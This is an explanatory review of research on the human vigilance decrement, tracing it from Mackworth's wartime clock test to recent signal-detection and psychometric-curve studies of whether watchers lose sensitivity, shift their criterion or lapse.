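# The vigilance decrement: why people miss more signals during a long watch, and whether machines do better

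## What is the vigilance decrement, and how was it discovered?

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals over an unbroken watch. A radar operator, a factory inspector or a guard watching security screens may do well for the first 15 minutes, then start to miss signals they would have caught easily at the start, or notice them more slowly. It affects people who are trained, willing and awake, even on tasks that look easy. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of some 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) name road safety, radiology, air-traffic control and civil defence among the fields where it matters. It is also a long-standing reason for giving a watch to a machine, but the problem returns when a person has to monitor that machine.

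Some neurologists use "vigilance" more loosely, for a general physiological state of the nervous system, and a few have complained that nobody can define the term. Klein and Feltmate disagree, arguing that the dictionary sense of being watchful, especially against danger, works well enough for people who study perception and performance. Researchers do not agree, however, on how that state changes during a long watch or how the change affects detection.

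### Radar over the Bay of Biscay

During the Second World War, German U-boats crossed the Bay of Biscay between their bases in occupied France and the Atlantic. Coastal Command, the Royal Air Force's maritime branch, sent aircraft to find them, in an offensive that the RAF's history of its wartime operational research dates to 1942 and 1943. The aircraft carried a radar set that crews called ASV, for "air to surface vessel". Its operator watched a small screen, often through a long flight, for the blip that would reveal a submarine on the surface.

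*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies Press chapter on the monitoring work of tank crews, reports that radar operators searching for submarines missed more and more blips as their watch went on, despite extensive training and obvious reasons to do well. The submarines they missed were free to attack Allied ships, and the RAF asked for a study of the problem.

Evidence from anti-submarine air patrols could only be suggestive, because an operator who overlooked a submarine did not know it, and neither did anyone else in the aircraft. A run of patrols with no sightings might mean that tired operators were missing submarines or that there were none to find. To measure how many signals people miss, researchers had to know when each signal occurred, so they needed to study the watch in a laboratory.

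In October 1939 the Flying Personnel Research Committee, formed that year to study the safety and efficiency of aircrew, assigned its psychological research to Frederic Bartlett's laboratory at Cambridge University (Waterson, 2011, *World War II and other historical influences*). In 1943 two researchers there, Kenneth Craik and Norman Mackworth, sent Coastal Command preliminary notes on the best length of watch for the ASV Mark III. The next year the Medical Research Council set up a unit for applied psychology with Craik as its director. Craik already thought that the studies of long watches would help determine the best length of work period in industry, according to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Notes on the work of the Medical Research Council Applied Psychology Unit*. He died in a road accident on the day the war ended, and Mackworth continued the research.

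Mackworth's 1948 paper cites earlier work on long spells of looking: a British report of 1932 on factory inspection, an Admiralty paper of 1943 on ships' look-outs and an American paper of 1944 on fatigue in radar operators. He contributed a task simple enough to score exactly, on which he could follow the same person's performance throughout a watch.

### The clock test

Mackworth's apparatus looked like a clock without numbers. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a six-inch pointer that moved in a circle over a plain white surface, jumping the same distance once every second. Very occasionally, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance. This double jump was the signal, standing in for the blip on the radar screen, and the watcher's only job was to report it. Anyone who wasn't looking at that moment could not detect the signal afterwards, because the pointer made another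 ordinary jump a second later and the plain face had no marks to show that a double jump had happened.

Accounts differ on how often the signals came. Shalev gives twelve in twenty minutes, while Millisecond's *Mackworth Clock Vigilance Test* (2011), a software version of the task, uses twelve in each half-hour round. Both would be right if all twelve signals came in the first twenty minutes of each half hour. Mackworth was interested in such gaps. One of his wartime reports, which Waterson dates to April 1945, was about the faulty perception that followed periods without signals. At twelve signals per half hour, a two-hour watch has 48 signals among 7,200 jumps, or one in 150, at times the watcher cannot predict.

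Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them. In the unbroken two-hour watch, detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes and then declined more gradually for the rest of the session, according to National Academies Press. Shalev calls the same fall drastic. The two descriptions can both be right, because the change is proportionally larger when measured by missed signals than by detected ones. For example, a watcher who misses 15 signals in 100 at first and 25 in 100 later has a detection rate only ten percentage points lower, but misses two-thirds more signals.

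Over the following two decades, many laboratories ran similar watches with light flashes, swinging pointers, radar pips and discs of slightly different sizes. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, combined 37 of these studies, all with simple visual signals. Plotted against time on watch, the results looked randomly scattered, and sorting the studies by how often signals came or how long they lasted did not help much. But studies in which watchers started at similar detection levels followed much the same curve. Detection fell by an average of about ten percentage points, with half of the loss in the first 15 minutes and nearly all of it by 35 minutes.

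That average has several limitations. Teichner fitted the curves by eye, and about as many studies found losses above ten points as below. He left out experiments with a continuously sweeping clock hand, in which the losses were usually far greater, a difference he attributed to tired eyes. Few of the studies had tested their watchers beforehand, so he took the best score from the first half hour as the starting level. The best of several unsteady scores tends to overstate a watcher's normal performance, so part of the later "loss" may be a return to normal. Another flaw makes the loss look smaller. Many experimenters reported one score for every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and Teichner pointed out that such long intervals hide the part of the curve where detection changes fastest. If half the loss comes in the first quarter of an hour, a score for the whole first half hour already includes much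 of the decline.

The half-hour limit that people often quote for a good watch is therefore approximate. The decline begins well before then, and on especially demanding tasks it can appear within the first few minutes.

People also respond more slowly as a watch goes on. Mackworth's successors measured response times as well as misses, and Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which people pressed a button at occasional flashes of light while also watching a Mackworth-style clock for double jumps. As an unbroken session went on, they caught fewer double jumps and responded to the flashes more slowly. Both changes were much smaller in a second group that had a 30-second interruption every five minutes. People detected the most double jumps and made the fewest false reports when they were also quickest to respond to the flashes. This is why the definition of the decrement covers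 both misses and delays.

### What restored the watchers' performance

Mackworth tried several ways of stopping the decline, and some worked well. A half-hour break after the first half hour brought detection back to its starting level. In his 1950 monograph, he reported that telling watchers how they were doing (knowledge of results) also reduced or removed the decrement. Amphetamine, a stimulant that British researchers were then testing on servicemen who had to stay awake, did the same for a time.

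Later accounts tend to describe the telephone experiment imprecisely. People watched the clock for two hours while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting made them worse at detecting signals overall. After an hour the telephone rang once, with a message encouraging them to try harder, and their detection rate rose sharply.

Another group had a second display beside the clock, on which a marker representing an aircraft entered a supposed danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had told them in advance to be on high alert while it was there and to expect more signals. The briefing made no difference. Reviewers such as Klein and Feltmate write that urging people to pay attention did not help. That fits the danger-zone result, but the telephone message was also an appeal for effort, and it worked.

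The experiment cannot show why one appeal succeeded and the other failed. The telephone call combined a message with a ring, a voice and a change of activity, and any of these might have produced the effect. The danger-zone group knew from the beginning what was coming, and only another visual cue on a display marked the moment when they were supposed to rouse themselves. Later researchers have studied breaks and feedback in far more detail.

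Some of these remedies were more practical than others for the crews over the Bay. Feedback was impossible because nobody on board knew which blips the operator had missed. Stimulants have obvious drawbacks. Breaks required a second person who could take over. Consistent with the laboratory findings, the wartime *Coastal Command Anti-Submarine Tactical Instruction* called for at least two look-outs on constant watch and a change of look-out every half hour whenever possible. That rule was for men searching the sea by eye, and it may owe as much to the experience of aircrews as to the research in Cambridge.

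### Sleep loss and time of day

The vigilance decrement is different from the effect of a short night's sleep, and the break experiment gives the best reason for thinking so. After half an hour's rest, the watchers did as well as they had at the start, although they had been awake for an hour longer. Half an hour's rest would not make up for a missed night's sleep. Still, amphetamine helped the watchers, which suggests they may simply have been getting sleepy. The Cambridge unit's early programme did not distinguish much between the two either, and its 1946 report put sleeplessness, prolonged continuous work and the effects of stimulant drugs under one heading.

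Alertness rises and falls over the day whether or not a person is watching anything. Around 1960 W. P. Colquhoun, who worked at the same unit, was finding that the vigilance of introverts and extroverts changed differently with the hour of testing. A difference between a morning group and an afternoon group may therefore have nothing to do with time on watch. A long session mixes the two effects, since by the end of a watch from two o'clock to four, it is also two hours later in the day. An experimenter can separate them by testing fresh people at four. If they do as well as the first group did at two, time of day did not cause the first group's decline.

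In ordinary life these influences add up, and they may make one another worse. A progress report for 1954 to 1960, put online by the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, records that losing one night's sleep harmed performance on long, dull tasks, the kind that produce the decrement, but not on arousing ones. A night guard who misses an intruder at five in the morning may be short of sleep, at a low point of the day and four hours into a watch, and the record of the miss will not show how much each contributed. The decrement is only the part that depends on time on watch, in a person who has slept and could have done the task well an hour earlier.

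### The terms of a watch

In vigilance research, a vigil is an unbroken period of watching for signals that come rarely and at unpredictable times. A signal, or target, is an event the watcher must report, such as a double jump of a clock pointer, a blip, or a knife in a suitcase. Most events are harmless. The event rate is the number of events, both signals and harmless ones, that the watcher has to judge per minute. For Mackworth's clock it was 60, one for every jump of the pointer.

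Prevalence is the share of items that contain a signal. With twelve double jumps in 1,800, it was about 0.7 percent. Event rate and prevalence can vary separately. One inspector might check ten items a minute, with one in ten faulty, while another checks a hundred a minute, with one in a hundred faulty. Both meet one fault a minute, but the second has ten times as many judgements to make and far less reason to expect a fault in any one item.

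These definitions suit a display that changes in distinct steps better than one that changes continuously, such as a driver's view of a motorway. Teichner ran into this difficulty with the sweeping clock hand, where the signal was a brief pause in a smooth movement. If the hand pauses three times a minute, the number of harmless events in that minute depends on how one divides the minute, and so do the event rate and the prevalence.

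For each event, the watcher either reports a signal or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. A hit is a signal that the watcher reports, and a miss is a signal that the watcher does not report. A false alarm is a harmless event reported as a signal, and a correct rejection is a harmless event that the watcher does not report. The hit rate is the share of signals reported, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events reported. The false-alarm rate is different from the share of alarms that are false, which also depends on prevalence.

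### Seeing a signal and deciding to report it

Researchers of Mackworth's generation mostly counted hits. They gave false alarms little attention because they believed the guessing correction dealt with them. The correction assumes that a watcher either detects a signal or does not, and sometimes guesses when he does not. Some hits are then lucky guesses, so the share of signals truly detected is (H − F) / (1 − F), where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate.

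At a symposium on vigilance that the US Office of Naval Research funded in 1961, Donald Broadbent, who had succeeded Mackworth as head of the Cambridge unit in 1958, argued for a different account. According to Klein and Feltmate, one participant had found that practice from one day to the next raised correct detections and lowered false alarms, and supposed Broadbent would say that the observers' criteria had become more stringent. Broadbent disagreed and explained at the blackboard that stricter observers would make fewer reports of every kind, so their correct detections and false alarms would both fall. If correct detections rise while false alarms fall, the observers have become better at telling signals from non-signals.

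He was explaining signal detection theory, which treats every report as a decision based on uncertain evidence. On this account, each jump of the pointer gives the watcher an impression of how far it moved. The impression varies from one jump to the next because the eye wanders or blinks, or the light is poor. Double jumps give larger impressions on average, but the ranges overlap, so a single jump can give the same impression as a double. The watcher can only set a threshold and report whatever exceeds it.

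In its usual form the theory assumes that the impressions from harmless events follow a bell curve, that those from signals follow another of the same width, and that the width (the standard deviation) is the unit of measurement. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, measured from the point halfway between those centres. A positive c means that the watcher demands more evidence than the halfway point would supply, and so reports less often. It follows that

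hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x), the cumulative normal distribution, is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The centre of the signal curve stands d′/2 above the halfway point, so the threshold is d′/2 − c below that centre, and Φ gives the share of signals that clear it. The centre of the harmless curve stands d′/2 below the halfway point, which accounts for the change of sign. An experimenter who has measured the two rates can work backwards. If z is the inverse of Φ, then d′ = z(H) − z(F), and c is minus half of z(H) + z(F).

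Suppose a watcher begins with d′ = 2 and c = 0.25, which gives a hit rate of Φ(0.75), or 77 percent, and a false-alarm rate of Φ(−1.25), or 10.6 percent. An hour later the hit rate has dropped to 60 percent. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

| | d′ | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 2.0 | 0.25 | 77% | 10.6% |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 2.0 | 0.75 | 60% | 4.0% |
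| Later, with lower sensitivity | 1.5 | 0.50 | 60% | 10.6% |

In the second row, the watcher can tell signals from harmless events as well as ever but needs more evidence before reporting a signal. In the third, signals have become harder to tell from harmless events. The hit rate is the same in both rows, but the false alarm rate differs. An experimenter who recorded only hits, as most early ones did, could not know which change had occurred. Out of 100 signals and 1,000 harmless events, both watchers miss about 17 more signals than at the start, but the one in the second row also raises about 66 fewer false alarms.

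In the third row c has also risen, although the watcher has not become any more reluctant to report a harmless event. This happens because c is the distance from the point halfway between the two curves to the threshold. The threshold has stayed 1.25 standard deviations above the centre of the harmless curve, but the signal curve has moved half a unit towards the harmless one. The halfway point has therefore moved a quarter of a unit away from the threshold, and c has risen by the same amount. Older papers often use another measure of the criterion, β, which is the height of the signal curve at the threshold divided by the height of the harmless curve there. β has the same problem, since its logarithm equals c times d′. It is about 1.6 in the first row, 4.5 in the second and 2.1 in the third. A rise in c or β is weak evidence that a watcher has grown more cautious unless false alarms have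 also fallen.

The guessing correction would have hidden all this. Applied to the three rows, it gives "true" detection rates of about 75, 58 and 55 percent. Both later watchers therefore appear to have stopped perceiving many signals, although the stricter one perceives them exactly as before.

Signal detection theory also has problems on a real watch, and they are worst when signals are rarest. People taking the clock test, or later tests based on it, make very few false alarms. Someone who presses the button once without cause in half an hour, among 1,788 ordinary jumps, has a false-alarm rate of 0.056 percent. A second stray press doubles that rate and lowers the estimate of d′ by about 0.2, as much as a fall in the hit rate from 77 to 71 percent would, so a single accidental press can look like a loss of sensitivity. Teichner, citing a warning to this effect by the psychologists John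 Swets and Alfred Kristofferson, concluded that the theory was the wrong tool for vigilance data and kept to percentages of signals detected. Most researchers adopted the theory, because the second and third rows of the table look alike if only percentages are compared.

A watcher who has only become stricter about what to report can still tell signals from non-signals as well as before, so a supervisor willing to accept more false alarms can recover many of the missed signals by asking for doubtful cases too. Where sensitivity has fallen, as in the third row, the same request can also bring the hit rate back to 77 percent, but the false-alarm rate then rises to about 23 percent, more than twice what it was at the start of the watch. Broadbent strongly suspected in 1961 that the usual decline was a change of criterion. Within two years Jane Mackworth and a colleague had reported a fall in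 d′, and the disagreement has continued ever since.

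## Do watchers see less as time passes, or report less?

Broadbent and Jane Mackworth published opposite answers in 1963. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory tested people with sounds and lights, and concluded that watchers became stricter about what to report while d′ stayed the same. Mackworth and Taylor used a continuous clock, the sweeping-hand kind that Teichner left out of his averages, and found that d′ fell.

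Each result had a weakness. Broadbent and Gregory found that watchers adopted a stricter criterion, but Klein and Feltmate point out that these watchers' detections did not decline. Mackworth and Taylor did find a decrement, and their forced-choice tests helped rule out the criterion as its cause. In these tests the watcher has to pick one of the alternatives, and so cannot miss a signal through reluctance to report it. Sensitivity still appeared to fall, but a watcher who had looked away would also do badly on a forced-choice test.

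Jerison and Pickett, in a review from the same year, asked whether watchers kept attending to the display at all. Eyes close or turn away, and a person can look straight at a screen while thinking about something else. During such a lapse there are usually no reports, true or false, and the signal detection formulas don't account for this. Suppose the watcher from the earlier table, with d′ = 2 and c = 0.25, keeps the same perception and standards but has a lapse of attention on one event in five. The hit rate falls from 77 to 62 percent and the false-alarm rate from 10.6 to 8.5 percent. The formulas then give d′ = 1.68 and c = 0.54, which looks like a loss of sensitivity and a stricter criterion, although neither sensitivity nor the criterion has changed.

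For decades most experimenters nevertheless used only d′ and the criterion. In 1965 Broadbent and Gregory tried again with a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds, using a slightly brighter flash as the signal. After every flash the watcher had to answer yes or no and say whether he was sure. They again found no fall in d′, and suggested that sensitivity might drop only in tasks that need difficult sensory adjustments. Klein and Feltmate think this highly unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor had found a loss at every level of difficulty from d′ = 3 down to d′ = 1, a range that includes Broadbent and Gregory's tasks. That is a good reply if "difficult" means hard to discriminate, but a weaker one if the difficulty is in following a moving hand with the eyes, as Teichner's guess about tired eyes would suggest.

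By 1970, when Swets and Kristofferson reviewed the evidence, more than ten studies had found no fall in d′, the measure of sensitivity. Most of the studies that did find one were by Jane Mackworth or Taylor and used the continuous clock. In Jane Mackworth's experiments with a series of flashes, where the signal was an occasional brighter flash, d′ fell when the flashes came quickly and held steady when they came slowly. When she compared the continuous clock with Norman Mackworth's jumping clock, d′ fell only on the continuous one. Swets added about 30 newer studies in 1977 and concluded that a loss of sensitivity was unlikely in a typical task. Where it did occur, it was about 20 percent, whereas a stricter criterion for reporting a signal accounted for at least part of the decline in detections in almost every case.

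### Speed and memory

Raja Parasuraman and D. R. Davies thought the conflicting results might come from differences between the tasks. In a 1977 paper they classified the existing experiments by the sense used, the number of sources to watch, the event rate and the type of comparison the watcher had to make. Event rate and type of comparison mattered.

In a simultaneous discrimination, the watcher has everything needed for the judgement at once. For example, two lights flash together, and the signal is that one is dimmer. In a successive discrimination, the watcher has to compare the event with a standard held in memory. The signal might be that both lights are slightly dimmer than usual. Parasuraman and Davies found that sensitivity declined only when a successive discrimination was combined with a fast event rate, meaning at least one event every 2.5 seconds.

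Parasuraman tested this directly in 1979, in experiments that Klein and Feltmate describe in detail. Four groups listened to sounds for three 15-minute blocks. In the simultaneous task, each event was a short burst of noise and the signal was a tone buried in it. In the successive task, each event was the tone itself and the signal was a small increase in its loudness. The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute, with one signal a minute at the slow rate and two at the fast rate, so about one event in 15 was a signal at both rates. Listeners rated their confidence on a four-step scale after every sound, which gives a firmer estimate of d′ than a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates.

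Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, as would happen if everyone had become stricter about reporting signals. Sensitivity fell only in the group that did the fast successive task.

But only one of the two auditory tasks required people to detect a sound in noise, so memory might not have been the cause. Parasuraman therefore ran a second experiment with pairs of lights. In one task the signal was that both lights dimmed, in another that one dimmed, and in the third that a small circle appeared inside one. Hits fell in all three tasks, but d′ fell only in the task where both lights dimmed, which required the watcher to rely on memory.

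The classification fits several older results. Broadbent and Gregory's flashes required memory but came slowly. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, a row of six discs appeared every two seconds, and the signal was a row with one larger disc. That task was fast but needed no memory. Neither team found a loss of sensitivity. The jumping clock fits less well, because the hand jumps every second and the watcher has to compare each jump with the remembered length of an ordinary one. Parasuraman allowed for such cases, since he claimed only that a fast successive task can reduce sensitivity, not that it always does.

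Lapses alone do not easily explain the 1979 results. If listeners had drifted off more often as time passed, d′ should have appeared to fall somewhat in every group. Lapses could explain the results only if fast successive tasks caused many more of them than the other three kinds of task, which is possible, but Parasuraman's data cannot confirm it.

### The 1995 meta-analysis

The next large review, by See, Howe, Warm and Dember (1995), reached a much broader conclusion. It pooled 42 studies of adults, published in English between 1980 and 1992, that reported some measure of sensitivity. For each of the 138 experimental conditions in these studies, where the data allowed, the reviewers subtracted the sensitivity score in the last period of the watch from the score in the first, then divided by a measure of how much people's scores fluctuated from one period to another. The average effect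 was 0.71, which means that the typical fall was about seven-tenths the size of the ordinary fluctuation, not that d′ fell by 0.71.

See and colleagues also distinguished between sensory tasks, in which signals differ physically from other events, and cognitive tasks, which use symbols such as letters or digits. In one cognitive task, watchers had to report every zero in a stream of blurred digits. The table gives the average effects as Klein and Feltmate reproduce them. The bracketed numbers of conditions add up to 136 of the 138.

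| Kind of task | Average loss with slow events | Average loss with fast events |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, sensory | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Simultaneous, cognitive | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Successive, sensory | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Successive, cognitive | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

If Parasuraman's rule were right, only successive tasks with fast events should show much of a loss. But 30 conditions with fast, simultaneous, sensory tasks gave an average of 0.74, as large as the average for fast successive tasks. Some of the other exceptions rest on very little data, including the 0.91 for slow simultaneous sensory tasks, which comes from seven conditions. See and colleagues concluded that watchers do become worse at telling signals from harmless events in many kinds of task.

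They kept part of the older classification. When they predicted the loss from all three task features together, event rate mattered a great deal in some combinations. For successive sensory tasks, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest, as Parasuraman would have expected. For simultaneous cognitive tasks, it rose from near zero to about 0.5. In the other two combinations, faster events went with slightly smaller losses.

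For the next two decades this was the strongest evidence that watchers see less as time passes. Its weakness was that pooling many studies evens out random errors but does not remove an error that most of them share.

### When there are no false alarms left to lose

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that researchers can mistake a stricter criterion for a loss of sensitivity, because most vigilance tasks produce few false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht explain in *Beyond detection rate* (2025) that experimenters recognise a stricter criterion when hits and false alarms fall together. If there were hardly any false alarms to begin with, they cannot fall much further, so the hits decline on their own and the change looks like a loss of sensitivity.

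Suppose a watcher has a d′ of 4 and sets the threshold three standard deviations above the centre of the harmless curve. If the threshold rises to 3.5 over the watch and nothing else changes, the hit rate falls from 84 to 69 percent. With 200 harmless events in each block, the watcher should average 0.27 false alarms in the first block and 0.05 in the last, so most such watchers will raise none in either. d′ cannot be calculated from a false-alarm rate of zero, so experimenters commonly enter half a false alarm instead, which here gives a rate of 0.25 percent. The calculated d′ is then 3.8 in the first block and 3.3 in the last. This half-unit fall comes entirely from the higher threshold, since true sensitivity stayed the same.

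Another measure, A′, is no safer, though many researchers had used it in the belief that it made no assumptions about bell curves. Klein and Feltmate describe simulations in which A′ fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral in either direction, whatever the true sensitivity. They had reported a small but statistically significant fall in A′, from 0.905 to 0.886, among people who each completed four sessions of a long attention test, and they now treat that loss as doubtful.

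To test their argument, Thomson, Besner and Smilek needed a task that would produce many false alarms. They showed people a stream of words and asked them to respond only to four-legged animals, such as "cougar" or "llama". Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, who obtained the original word lists, describe the full design in *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?* (2018). Each word appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a gap of 1.1 seconds, so 500 words took about 11 minutes. In the standard version, every block of 100 words held 10 signals and 90 neutral words, such as "apple" and "phone". The other version replaced 10 of the neutral words in each block with lures, animals without four legs such as "canary" and "lobster". People often responded to the lures by mistake.

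When Thomson and colleagues analysed all the responses in the usual way, both groups appeared to lose sensitivity and to adopt a stricter criterion. When they compared only signals with lures, where there were enough false alarms to measure, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity did not fall. They concluded that the supposed loss of sensitivity had little basis in fact.

### The reply, and a replication

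In *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) objected, among other things, that signal detection theory in its usual form has two kinds of event, but the lure task has three. A watcher might use one threshold to separate neutral words from lures and another to separate lures from signals. There are three sensitivities to measure, and showing that one held steady does not show that the others did. Fraulini and colleagues also pointed out that rare false alarms distort measures of the criterion as well as of sensitivity.

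They were right about the criterion. In the worked example above, the true value of c rises by 0.5 and the calculated value by only 0.25. This is reason to distrust both measures, but it does not help show that sensitivity really falls.

Fraulini and colleagues' practical objections to the study by Thomson and colleagues were that people did the task online, wherever and with whomever they liked, that it lasted only about 12 minutes, and that judgements about words may behave differently from judgements about lights and tones. They also thought Thomson and colleagues had passed over the large body of work behind the 1995 meta-analysis. They accepted that criteria shift during a watch, but called it "premature" to give up on changes in sensitivity.

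The lure experiment has other limits. Knowing whether a walrus has four legs is partly a matter of knowledge, and people who get it wrong in the first minute will probably get it wrong in the tenth, however tired they are. With ten lures in a block, each person's false-alarm rate can only move in steps of ten percentage points, so a modest loss of sensitivity could easily go unnoticed.

In 2018, several of the same critics published a laboratory version of the task with 130 students. The decrement appeared there too, with fewer detections and slower responses, although performance recovered somewhat in the last two of the five blocks. Claypoole and colleagues reproduced the result with the corrected measures that Thomson's team had proposed, but not with the traditional ones. People who saw the lures also detected fewer real signals than people who did not, both online and in the laboratory,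 although the lures were meant only to add false alarms. Because the conclusion depended on which formula the researchers chose, they needed a better way to measure what was changing.

### Four changes, one curve

A yes-or-no task with one kind of signal gives only two measurements, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. These are not enough to determine all the things that might have changed, which include sensitivity, the criterion, the lapse rate and the guess rate (how likely the watcher is to report a signal during a lapse).

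McCarley and Yamani proposed to get more information by varying the strength of the signal. In their line of experiments, a typical task shows two small marks on a screen, and the watcher has to report when the gap between them exceeds a set distance. The gap varies from one event to the next, from clearly too small to clearly large enough. The experimenter plots the share of events that the watcher reports against the size of the gap, and gets a psychometric curve, usually shaped like an S. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2024), in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, set out which part of the curve reflects which change. In symbols,

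chance of a report = (1 − λ) × F((x − k) / σ) + λ × g

Here x is the strength of the event, and F is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The cutoff k is the strength at which an attentive watcher reports half the time, and σ is the amount of noise in that watcher's perception. The lapse rate is λ and the guess rate is g.

A stricter criterion raises k and moves the whole curve to the right. Lower sensitivity means a larger σ, which makes the curve less steep. Lapses change the ends of the curve. The top levels off below 100 percent because a watcher who is not attending misses even an obvious signal unless he happens to guess yes. The bottom stays slightly above zero because he occasionally guesses yes when there is no visible signal. If he lapses on 20 percent of events and guesses yes on 10 percent of those, the curve runs from 2 percent to 82 percent.

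Very easy signals are the main evidence on whether attention lapses, because an attentive person would never miss them. If watchers miss a larger share of them as time passes, lapses must be the reason, since a modest change of criterion or a modest loss of sensitivity would not have that effect.

### What the curves have shown

McCarley and Yamani (2021) first applied the method in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*. They compared the first and last blocks of a visual task that 99 young adults had completed, and found a stricter criterion, more lapses and a loss of sensitivity. These results seemed to support every side of the debate, and the loss of sensitivity appeared even though the method was designed to avoid the artefacts.

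Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez soon applied the same analysis to existing data from 553 people who had taken a longer attention test. Part of the test required them to notice when an arrow was slightly above or below its usual position. A conventional analysis had shown a highly significant fall in A′, a measure of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate recount that psychometric curves instead gave evidence for lapses. The criterion also became stricter. Román-Caballero and colleagues suggested that McCarley and Yamani's watchers had to remember a standard, and that this memory might have become less exact while their vision did not decline. This revived Parasuraman's idea about successive discrimination in a new form.

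The next experiments did not settle whether watchers see less as time passes. Gyles, McCarley and Yamani (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, ran the two-mark task online with groups of 102 and 192 people and compared the first four minutes with the last four. They reported "decisive" evidence (by convention, data that favour one explanation over another by more than 100 to 1) for a stricter criterion, more lapses and fewer positive guesses. They had no strong evidence for or against a change in sensitivity. A preregistered replication by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, also attributed most of the decrement to the criterion and lapses.

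McCarley and colleagues then designed an experiment to make any loss of sensitivity as easy as possible to detect. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (2026), 356 people judged the gap between two marks embedded in flickering visual noise, at a forced pace of 40 events a minute. The researchers found decisive evidence for a stricter criterion, more lapses and fewer positive guesses, and decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The evidence against a loss is stronger than a failure to find one, because they compared models with and without the loss and the data clearly favoured the one without it.

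McCarley and colleagues also reanalyzed the earlier data that had shown a loss of sensitivity. They concluded that the loss came from model misspecification, meaning that the fitted curve could not represent something the watchers were doing. The change then has to show up in another part of the fit. For instance, a model with no separate guess rate may fit a drop at the bottom of the curve by changing the curve's steepness, which the experimenter would then read as a change in sensitivity.

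This result also fits poorly with Parasuraman's taxonomy. People had to compare each gap with a set distance held in memory, and events came every 1.5 seconds. He would have classified this as a fast successive discrimination, the kind of task in which he expected sensitivity to fall. One experiment does not refute him, since he never claimed that the loss was inevitable, but it does remove the best recent evidence in his favour. It also counts against the idea that memory of the set distance becomes less exact.

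Researchers outside this group have reached a similar result with a different method. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, showed people a stream of images, most for 1.64 seconds and one in ten for 2.04 seconds, and asked them to call every image "short" or "long". Because people had to answer every time, failures to respond could be counted separately from judgements that an image was short. These failures became more common but did not account for the decline in detections. The criterion rose by about 0.07 per five-minute block, while d′ fell by about 0.02, which was not statistically distinguishable from no change. The margin of error allows a fall in d′ of about 0.06 per block, so this is weaker evidence against a loss of sensitivity than the 356-person experiment.

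The pattern also holds for some less common kinds of judgement. In *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task*, people judged whether a mark's position came from a narrow or a wide spread around the middle of the display, so a signal could lie far to either side. The modellers again attributed the decline to a stricter criterion, lapses and a change in guessing.

In the 2024 study, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley replaced the marks with columns of three-digit readings. Watchers had a second and a half to judge whether each set of numbers came from a distribution with a higher or a lower average. Over time, lapses increased and positive guesses became rarer, but people's estimates became less noisy. These changes partly cancelled out, and the visible decline was small. The researchers also question some of the cognitive tasks used in older studies. An attentive person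 will almost never be unsure whether two clearly printed digits differ by more than one, so mistakes are probably slips or guesses. Signal detection theory was not built to describe such errors, so a loss of sensitivity calculated from them may be spurious.

Conventional analyses still show large drops in d′. In an 18-minute task reported in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026), d′ fell from the first block to the last by slightly more than one standard deviation of the individual changes among people who received no feedback, and by less among those who did. This d′ was based on hit and false-alarm rates, so more frequent lapses would have lowered it even if everyone could still tell signals from other events as well as before. Such results cannot count against the findings from psychometric curves, because either a loss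 of sensitivity or more frequent lapses could produce them.

A loss of sensitivity may matter less in practice than it once seemed. In their review of the modelling work, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley note that a real loss might lower the detection rate only slightly, and that the shift of criterion appears to account for most of the decline. Lapses still deserve more attention than their share of the misses might suggest. A supervisor can try to counter the shift of criterion by asking watchers to report doubtful cases, but this does not help with signals that arrived while a watcher was thinking about something else.

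### What short tasks leave open

The case against a loss of sensitivity rests mostly on short laboratory tasks. The lure experiment took about 11 minutes, and most of the curve-fitting studies compared one four-minute block with another. Teichner's averages suggest that half the decline in detections comes in the first 15 minutes, so these experiments cover an important part of it, but they cannot show whether sensitivity begins to fall in the second hour of a watch.

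The signals were also far more common than on most real watches. One event in five was a signal in the number-reading task and one in ten in Skinner's, compared with about one in 150 on Mackworth's clock. This is hard to avoid, because fitting a curve requires many signals of different strengths. At 40 events a minute and one signal in 150, a person would get only 16 signals in an hour, too few to fit a curve for that person alone.

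Jerison saw the same conflict at a symposium in 1976. The psychologist Donald Norman had advised him to change the experiment so that watchers would make more false alarms, which would allow him to use signal detection theory properly. Jerison replied that the scarcity of false alarms might be part of what made the task a watch. Skinner and Giesbrecht now recommend something similar. In their proposed task, watchers look for images that stay on screen slightly too long, and instructions, rewards or a higher share of signals encourage more false alarms. The decline appears within about three minutes, so an experimenter can produce it several times in one session, which would make the measurements more reliable. But the task would be even less like a long, quiet night watch with nothing to report.

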